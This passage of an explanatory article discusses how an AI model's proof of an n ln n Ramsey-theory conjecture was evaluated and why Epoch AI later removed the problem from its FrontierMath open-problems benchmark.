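Four attempts are too few to rank individual models, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 32 percent chance of failing all four. The difference between the two groups is harder to explain by chance. If all 24 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the probability that all five successes would come from the first three models would be just under 2 percent.

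Luck could also explain why GPT-5.4 Pro failed in Epoch AI's first test but succeeded for Barreto and Price, since GPT-5.4 (xhigh), a different version of the model, solved the problem in only half of its attempts. So it is unclear whether the encouraging words in Barreto and Price's prompt made any difference.

These models could have looked up the solution if someone had already posted it online and the scaffold had a search tool when Epoch AI ran them. The FAQ in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the scaffold had one by July 2026. Epoch AI doesn't report that any model looked up the solution.

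Several models available in early 2026 could find a better construction, but the runs tested only that task. Epoch AI didn't check whether the other models could also write a self-contained proof of the n ln n conjecture.

### How important was the result?

Brian called the proof "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". He and Larson had failed to prove the conjecture when they wrote their paper and in several attempts since. He also considered the matching upper and lower bounds unusually good for a problem in Ramsey theory.

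Brian had already wondered whether an approach like the model's might work, but it had seemed hard to carry out. The solution may therefore owe more to finding the exact numbers of shared vertices that make an existing idea work than to a completely new idea. This was typical of AI results in mathematics at the time. According to the overview in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), even the most impressive ones as of July 2026 had applied known techniques rather than developed new theory.

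Before the problem was solved, Brian rated it "moderately interesting", the lowest of the four levels in the collection. He expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal and fairly likely to lead to further mathematics. He also guessed that an expert would need one to three months. Epoch AI defined the time needed as how long the most suitable mathematician, working full time, would take to have a 50 percent chance of success. Estimates for the first 14 problems ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the mathematicians warned that such guesses might be no better than noise.

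On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, "in hindsight", it wasn't notable enough. According to the problem page, this judgment didn't depend on the content of the AI solution. Epoch AI expanded the benchmark to 50 problems the same day.

The standard had become stricter since the pilot version. At first, the mathematicians who contributed problems rated their own. By July, an editorial board of three mathematicians was reviewing every submission. For the lowest level, "moderately interesting", Epoch AI now required a problem to be at least ten years old and at least two independent teams to have worked on it. Epoch AI didn't say which requirement the H(n) problem failed, but Brian and Larson had introduced it only seven years earlier.

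The timing is still awkward, because Epoch AI had described the benchmark as a way to record how interesting problems are before AI solves them, partly so that nobody could be accused of changing the standard later. Its FAQ says that it would be "disappointing to downgrade a problem's notability after it was solved". But an age limit doesn't depend on who solves a problem. Brian's view is also compatible with Epoch AI's decision, since a result can excite the few people who work on a question without being notable to mathematicians in general.

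### The planned paper

Brian plans to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further results based on the model's ideas. Barreto and Price can choose to be coauthors. Epoch AI's page still described the paper as planned in late November 2026, and it doesn't appear to have come out by then. GPT-5.4 Pro's own write-up is available from that page.
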